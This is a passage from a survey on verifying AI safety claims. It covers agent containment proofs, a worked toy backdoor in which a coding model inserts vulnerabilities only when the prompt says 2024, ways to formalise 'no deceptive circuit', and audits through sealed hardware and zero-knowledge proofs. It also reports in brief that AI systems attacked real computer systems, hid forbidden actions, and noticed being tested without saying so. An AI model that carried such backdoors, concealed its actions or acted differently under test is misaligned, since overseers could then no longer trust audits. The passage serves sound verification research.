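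Moon and Varshney (2026) take this narrower route in *Containment Verification*. They prove properties of the software through which an AI agent acts, and assume nothing about the agent. Their proof treats the AI as a procedure that may return any action the software recognises, and the software must obey a stated policy whichever action it receives. For example, if the policy bans payments above $100, the proof must show that the software blocks a payment of $101 however often the model requests it.

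Moon and Varshney applied their method to PocketFlow, a small framework for building agents, and checked the proof in Dafny, a language for verified programs. The guarantee assumes that every effect on the outside world passes through the verified software, so a bug in the operating system could still let an agent bypass that software. Their method does not cover truthfulness or non-deception, so if the policy allows emails to customers, an agent can still lie in them.

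AI agents wrote both the specification and the proof, so they might choose a specification that is trivially true. To reduce this risk, the system withholds some information from the agents that derive the safety properties, and automatic tests reject specifications that are empty or do not distinguish good behaviour from bad. People still have to decide whether the policy bans the right things.

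ARC hopes to replace proofs with estimates, which would relax the demand for certainty but still require a formal definition of catastrophic failure and a description of the inputs the model will receive. If the definition is poor, training a model to lower the estimate would run into Goodhart's law again.

### Why claims of absence need the whole model

Containment limits what a model can do, whatever happens inside it. A mechanistic claim about safety is often a claim that something is absent from the model, which is much harder to establish than what one part does.

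Suppose a coding model inserts a vulnerability whenever an internal score exceeds 0.5. Let *x* be the last two digits of the year in the prompt, from 0 to 99. Three neurons feed the score:

*A* = ReLU(*x* − 23), *B* = ReLU(*x* − 24), *C* = ReLU(*x* − 25)

score = *A* − 2*B* + *C*.

| Year in the prompt | *A* | *B* | *C* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
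| 2025 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2026 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The score is zero in every other year too, so the model inserts vulnerabilities only in 2024.

The easiest claim to check is that a part does something, such as "*A* measures how far the year is past 2023". A program can confirm this from *A*'s weights alone.

Showing that a part does nothing else takes more work. Proving that *A* affects only the vulnerability score requires following every connection that leaves *A*. This is simple in this example, but in a language model many later components may read the same activations.

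Showing that no part of the model inserts vulnerabilities requires accounting for everything that can affect the score. Suppose auditors have explained neurons *B* and *C* but not the remaining neuron, *A*. Together, *B* and *C* contribute −2*B* + *C*, which is never above zero, so the model looks safe. That conclusion is false because of *A*, even though the auditors' findings about *B* and *C* are correct.

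Inspecting each neuron separately would not be enough either, because none of the three responds only to 2024 and the trigger appears only when their outputs combine. Three neurons form seven possible groups, while 300 neurons form about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>, so auditors cannot inspect every group in a large model.

A proof doesn't have to explain every neuron. If it showed that *A* never adds more than 0.4, the score could not exceed 0.5, even if *A*'s purpose were unknown. But it needs such a limit for every unexplained part, and in a deep network the limits can easily add up to a vacuous bound.

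In this example, a program could try all 100 years. Nobody can try every prompt on a language model, so a claim that something is absent needs either a complete account of the model or a tight limit on whatever the account leaves out.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

In December 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced that Anthropic's interpretability team, one of the leading teams working towards a complete account of models, had changed direction. The team had mainly aimed to break models into readable components and describe how these interact. It now prioritizes work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with research that describes models' thinking at other levels of abstraction.

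One reason is that a complete account has proved difficult. Lindsey also describes more urgent uses for interpretability. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss problems. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so.

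Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions it can measure.

Neither team has shown that complete explanation is impossible, and some researchers have become more hopeful. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. It attributes much of the apparent mess in an early image model to the model's architecture and to weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, up from almost none.

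If this holds for language models, claims about the function of particular parts would be much easier to support. Claims that something is absent would still depend on the remaining neurons and on how the understood ones combine. In the example above, auditors who understood two thirds of the neurons reached the wrong answer.

Anthropic's newer tools give up completeness for readability. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers supported these findings with other methods, which matters because the training rewards accurate rebuilding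 but does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions. Lindsey says such tools already support monitors Anthropic runs in production but are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

### Writing "this model has no deceptive circuit" as a formula

Even a complete and readable account of a model would leave open what to look for. Zhao's safety assertions name the absence of deceptive circuits as a property to record but give no metric for it. A first attempt at a formula might be:

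There is no circuit *C*, input *x* and statement *p* such that

asserts(*x*, *p*) and believes(*x*, not *p*) and aims(*x*, *p*) and causes(*C*, *x*, *p*).

One safety property, stated in words, is that no circuit makes the model assert something it believes is false in order to make the reader believe it. Each term needs a definition, and every available definition leaves out part of the term's meaning.

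| Term | One choice and what it loses | Another choice and what it loses |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The weights alone: ignores the tools, memory and instructions that a company adds | The whole product: the proof must cover all its software and may fail after any update |
| Circuit | Groups of up to ten components: misses larger mechanisms | Any group: far too many to check one by one |
| Input | A set of test prompts: misses triggers outside the set | Every possible text: one meaningless string can make the claim false |
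| Asserts | Literal statements: misses half-truths and omissions | Whatever a reader would infer: needs a model of the reader |
| Believes | The output of a probe: includes the probe's mistakes | What the model says in other contexts: a consistent liar passes |
| Aims | Leave the term out: counts fiction and role-play as deception | Require a goal: needs a formal definition of a goal |
| Causes | The assertion disappears without the circuit: misses circuits with a backup | The circuit alone produces the assertion: misses circuits that need help from other parts |

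"Believes" is probably the hardest term to specify. A natural language autoencoder might describe an activation as "the model knows this is false", but a program would need another language model to decide whether that sentence meets the definition of belief. Dalrymple and colleagues put specifications that a black-box AI interprets near the bottom of their scale, because nobody can verify the interpretation.

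A poor definition can also make the formula true of every model. If a probe for false beliefs never responds, "believes" is never satisfied and the proof is trivial. An author could guard against this by testing the definition on a model deliberately trained to deceive. If the formula holds for that model too, the definition is useless. Passing the test is only modest evidence that the definition works, since a model that learned to deceive in another way might represent its beliefs differently.

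For now, an author could make a much narrower claim: "On these 10,000 prompts, this probe never gives a score above 0.5 to a statement that the model asserts." If the record specifies how to identify assertions, a program can check this claim exactly. Readers can see that it covers one probe and one set of prompts, and judge how much evidence it provides about deception.

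## Whether outsiders can check claims about secret weights

A program can check that a probe never scores above 0.5 on 10,000 prompts, but only if it can read the model's activations, which normally requires the weights. Patching experiments, causal scrubbing and proofs about weights also require access to the model's internals. Leading developers keep their weights secret, so a customer or regulator who can only send prompts and read replies cannot repeat these checks.

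An outsider could still get evidence in four ways.

| Arrangement | What the outsider learns | What the outsider must trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| An evaluator works inside the company | Whatever findings the evaluator may publish | The evaluator, and the company's word that it supplied the right weights | Experts' time and some risk of leaks |
| Sealed hardware runs the test and signs the result | The result of an agreed program on a model with a known hash | The hardware's maker and the software in the sealed area | Slower or more expensive computing |
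| The developer gives a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else | The result of an agreed calculation on weights the developer has committed to | The cryptography and the checking software | Tens of times the computing of an ordinary run |
| The developer publishes the weights | Anything that anyone can find out | Very little | The developer gives up its secret and cannot take the weights back |

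Only an inside evaluator or published weights allow open-ended investigation. Sealed hardware and zero-knowledge proofs cover only a calculation that somebody has already specified. An evaluator with the weights can revise an explanation after it tests badly, as Redwood Research's team did with its first account of induction heads. But the public has to take an inside evaluator's word for the findings. Evaluators could make their work easier to check by publishing their code and the hash of the weight file, so that a second evaluator could repeat the work.

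### Tests in sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a computer whose memory even the machine's owner cannot read or change. The hardware hashes the software in the sealed area and signs the hashes with a key that nobody can extract. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this to test models:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test code and data.
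2. The sealed area shows by a signature which software it is running. The developer then sends it the encrypted model, and the auditor sends the encrypted test.
3. The sealed area runs the test and publishes a signed result with the hashes of the model, code and data.
4. When somebody later uses the model, another sealed area confirms that the model's hash matches the published one and signs each reply.

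The auditor tests the model without seeing its weights, and the test is hidden from the developer, who therefore cannot train the model to pass it. Schnabl and colleagues ran only behavioural benchmarks, but the test code could also patch activations or apply a probe.

The scheme was tested on Amazon's servers with a version of Llama-3.1-8B compressed to 4 bits per weight, using 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks.

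| Setup | Tokens per second | Price per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy on general-knowledge questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed area, four CPU cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Four CPU cores, not sealed | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| GPU, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

Schnabl and colleagues report that a sealed run costs 2.2 times as much as an unsealed CPU run and 21.7 times as much as a GPU run. But by their prices, the sealed run costs about 48 times as much as the GPU run, and 21.7 is the ratio between the unsealed CPU run and the GPU run. Most of the difference comes from using CPUs. They expect a version on GPUs that support sealed computing to cost perhaps five times as much as an ordinary run.

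The scheme also lets a developer test a compressed model and deploy the full one, with a signed statement that the compressed model was made from the full one. That statement doesn't show that the two behave alike. In the table, the compressed model scored about seven points lower, partly because of other differences in the setup.

Everyone has to trust the hardware's maker, and researchers have broken into sealed areas before. Running the same test on several makers' hardware would make a result harder to forge, but it would also make the weights easier to steal, because a thief would have to break into only one of them.

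### A zero-knowledge proof of an evaluation, step by step

A zero-knowledge proof lets outsiders rely on mathematics instead of trusting a chip. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full demonstration for many kinds of model. Such a proof could support, for example, a developer's claim that its secret network for finding the largest of four numbers gets at least 990 of 1,000 test inputs right.

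1. Commit to the weights. The developer publishes a commitment, which is a short fingerprint computed from the weights and a secret random number. Nobody can work out the weights from it, and the developer cannot find other weights that fit it.
2. Run the test. The developer runs the network in the ordinary way and stores the 1,000 answers.
3. Prove the run. A program turns the network's arithmetic into equations, then produces a proof that the developer knows weights that fit both the commitment and the equations.
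4. Verify the proof. The outsider's program checks it against the commitment, the inputs and the answers, then counts the correct ones.

The developer can also prove the count itself and keep the individual answers private, so that rivals cannot use them to train a copy of the model. However, outsiders then cannot check the answers for other problems, such as much lower accuracy for some groups in a face-recognition system that is accurate overall.

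The outsider does far less work than the developer because a few random checks can expose an error anywhere in a long calculation. Much of a network's computation is adding up products, and many proof systems check such sums with a method called sumcheck. Suppose the developer has committed to a secret table of four numbers and claims that the numbers add up to 10.

| | *y* = 0 | *y* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
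| *x* = 0 | 3 | 1 |
| *x* = 1 | 4 | 2 |

The formula *f*(*x*, *y*) = 3 + *x* − 2*y* gives all four entries, and it also has values at points outside the table.

1. The developer adds *f*(*x*, 0) and *f*(*x*, 1) and sends the result, 4 + 2*x*. The outsider puts in 0 and 1, gets 4 and 6, and confirms that they add up to 10.
2. The outsider picks a random value for *x*, say 5, for which 4 + 2*x* is 14. The developer sends *f*(5, *y*) = 8 − 2*y*. Putting in 0 and 1 gives 8 and 6, which add up to 14.
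3. The outsider picks a random value for *y*, say 3, for which 8 − 2*y* is 2. The developer uses the commitment to show that *f*(5, 3) really is 2.

A developer who claimed a total of 11 would have to send a different first line, such as 4 + 3*x*. Two different lines meet at most at one point, so they almost certainly differ at a random *x*. The developer then has to prove another false total in the next round, and at the end the commitment gives the true value. A table of a billion numbers needs only 30 rounds.

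Real systems pick numbers from a vast range, so a false claim is extremely unlikely to pass by chance. They generate each "random" number by hashing the earlier messages, so the outsider need not take part and anyone can check the proof later. They also have to disguise the messages, because the undisguised lines reveal something about the table. For steps that are not sums, such as softmax, the developer proves that each pair of input and output appears in a fixed table of valid pairs.

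### From a tiny model to 400 billion parameters

South and colleagues needed 2,781 seconds to prove one run of nanoGPT, a language model with 250,000 parameters, and 2.69 seconds to verify the proof. A language model runs once for every token it writes, so even one-token answers to 1,000 test questions would have taken about 32 days to prove one after another.

Later systems are far faster. The figures in this table come from different hardware and settings, so they give only a rough comparison.

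| System | Model | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|
| South and colleagues, 2024 | nanoGPT, 250,000 parameters | 2,781 seconds per run |
| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens |
| Attestable, 2026 | Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 53 tokens per second |
| FlashProve, 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters | 111 tokens per second |
| Sable, 2026 | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds |

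The zkLLM and Attestable figures come from a survey by Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. The Attestable figure is the company's own, and noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Attestable calls it an alpha result.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve as a way for a provider to commit to a model and then prove that each response came from it. Anthropic also thinks such proofs could help verify that companies comply with rules on the pace of AI development. According to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), proving takes 70 to 95 times as much work as an ordinary run. At the speed in the table, 1,000 questions of up to 1,024 tokens with one-token answers would take about two and a half hours on one GPU. Llama 4 Maverick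 has 1.6 million times as many parameters as nanoGPT, though it uses only about 16 billion for each token.

By default, a FlashProve proof confirms only one token of a reply. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proves whole replies, including the random choices made while generating them, but this takes 41 to 50 times as long as an ordinary run. Sable's proofs are also not zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights, so the system suits models whose weights are already public. It could show, for example, that a hosting company runs the open model it advertises.

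Both systems replace the model's floating-point arithmetic with exact whole-number arithmetic, which changes the model slightly. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same most likely token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions. Solberg reports that FlashProve's version differs from the original at 6.8 per cent of positions on one set of texts and 9.4 per cent on another. A proof therefore applies only to the whole-number version, and a developer who wants it to cover its product has to serve that version.

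Checking only part of the calculation saves time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a protocol that reveals only the neurons along a path through the network. It commits to a run in 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove a run of Llama-2-7B when the same researchers tested it on their equipment. But the proof has to include the weights along the path, and it can miss errors elsewhere. In *NanoZK*, Wang (2026) proves each layer separately, so an auditor with limited resources can check only the layers that affect the output most. Wang warns that the full guarantee still requires checking every layer.

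In September 2026, *Beyond Training* rated zero-knowledge proofs of inference as "Requires R&D" and found that none of the four vendors it examined offered them. FlashProve, which came out two months later, weakens the objection that such proofs are impossibly slow for large models, but it is only a prototype.

### Proofs about mechanisms

These systems prove what a model outputs, but they could also prove the result of a patching experiment, which is a fixed calculation too. For the toy network's claim record, the developer could commit to the weights and prove that 99.1 per cent of the 10,000 pairs gave the predicted answer. The proof would have to cover two runs per pair and the swap between them. Outsiders could then check the figure without seeing the weights, which would meet the second level of checking, reproduction. They would still have to judge whether the experiment supports the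 claim.

With a compact proof, a developer could prove in zero knowledge that Gross and colleagues' calculation gives a lower bound of 0.95 on accuracy for the committed weights. Outsiders would then know that the network is at least 95% accurate without seeing its weights. Because the explanation shortens the calculation, this would take less work than proving a run of the network on every input. The method can't yet be used for large language models because nobody has a useful bound to prove for them.

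### How a certified model can still fail

South and colleagues warn that a certified result is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". For example, in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) obtained a valid certificate for a model that scored over 99 per cent on the audit data and under 30 per cent on fresh data of the same kind.

The attack succeeded even though the cryptography worked as intended. It assumes that the developer sees the audit data before committing to a model, and then designs training data that will make the model do well on the audit and badly elsewhere. Even a proof that the developer trained the model honestly on that data would not reveal this manipulation, and simple statistical comparisons of the training and audit data did not detect it. Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification schemes and found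 six at least partly vulnerable.

The proposed remedy requires the developer to commit to the model before the auditor draws fresh test data, which must be independent of the model and its training data. The auditor cannot safely reuse the test data once the developer has learned much of it.

Audits of a model's internals need the same precaution, because a developer who knew which probe an auditor would use could train the model so that the probe would not detect deception. In a zero-knowledge proof, the developer runs the test and must see the probe, so the auditor should reveal it only after the developer has committed to the weights. Sealed hardware can keep the probe secret throughout, but neither precaution improves a probe that is poor at detecting deception.

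### Tying a result to the model people use

A developer could pass an audit with one model and then serve another. Ruling this out requires a separate proof or signature for each reply that refers to the same commitment or hash as the audit. The developer can send the reply immediately and the proof later, because generating the proof requires only a record of the run.

Proving every reply would be expensive, so South and colleagues suggest letting users challenge the provider to prove particular ones. Suppose the provider secretly uses a cheaper model for 1 per cent of replies. The chance that 300 random challenges include at least one of them is

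1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup> ≈ 95 per cent.

If the provider switched models for only one reply in a million, 300 challenges would almost certainly miss it. Users can also challenge replies that look suspicious.

Each update to a model changes its commitment, so the developer has to repeat the audit. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) points out that the developer can compute the commitment once and reuse it in every later audit of the same weights, which reduces the work.

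A product includes software and instructions as well as the model. If the developer adds hidden instructions to each prompt, a proof about the product has to cover them without revealing them. A proof about one model also provides no information about other models the developer might be running internally.

### Certificates for an agent's actions

Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes a related method for AI agents, which act as well as answer questions. An agent would attach a certificate to an action, such as a payment, to show that the action obeys a formal policy. It would work as follows:

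1. The system's operator writes the policy in logic.
2. A compiler turns the policy into a formula that equals zero when the action obeys it and is positive otherwise.
3. The agent, or a program working with it, proves that the formula equals zero.
4. The receiving system checks the proof and rejects the action if the check fails.

In Gabbay's translation, "*a* equals *b*" becomes (*a* − *b*)², "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. Suppose the policy allows payments only to supplier 7 or supplier 9, and only in currency 1. For supplier *s* and currency *c*, the formula is

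(*s* − 7)² × (*s* − 9)² + (*c* − 1)².

A payment to supplier 9 in currency 1 gives 0, so the agent can prove that the payment is allowed. A payment to supplier 8 in the same currency gives 1.

The certificate contains the proof and the action, and identifies the policy and the approved settings for checking. As in proof-carrying code, the receiver does not have to trust whoever supplies the proof, but here the proof can also hide private data. A certificate is therefore useful when the policy depends on something the bank may not see, such as a customer's medical records. A bank that can see the supplier and the currency could check this policy itself with a few lines of code.

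Gabbay has not yet measured the resources needed to produce certificates. The certificates cover an agent's actions, not its internals, so an agent with bad goals could obtain a valid certificate for any action the policy allows. Gabbay stresses that the mathematics cannot show that the policy itself is right.

### What the law asks developers to show

The law mostly requires written explanations from developers. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies must assess and reduce the risks of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Companies that sign the code give the EU's AI Office a report on each such model, which must explain why they consider the risks acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. The report is close to a safety case with its main defeaters listed, but companies can write it in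 ordinary prose.

The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, restrict the model's sale, and fine the company.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model. The report must summarise the company's assessment of catastrophic risk and describe the extent of any outside evaluators' involvement, but the law does not require companies to use outside evaluators. Brundage and colleagues propose going further by giving independent auditors secure access to non-public information.

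None of these main duties requires evidence about a model's internal mechanisms or a machine-readable safety argument. The AI Act does require machine-readable marks, but on AI-generated content. It also requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, a requirement that *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) discusses. These logs can help investigators reconstruct what a system did, but they need not contain activations.

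The Commission's power to appoint experts may matter more for mechanistic claims than any of the reporting duties. The Act lets the Commission request access to a model through an interface or other technical means, which could let those experts test a developer's claims about the model's internals, though the Act does not require them to.
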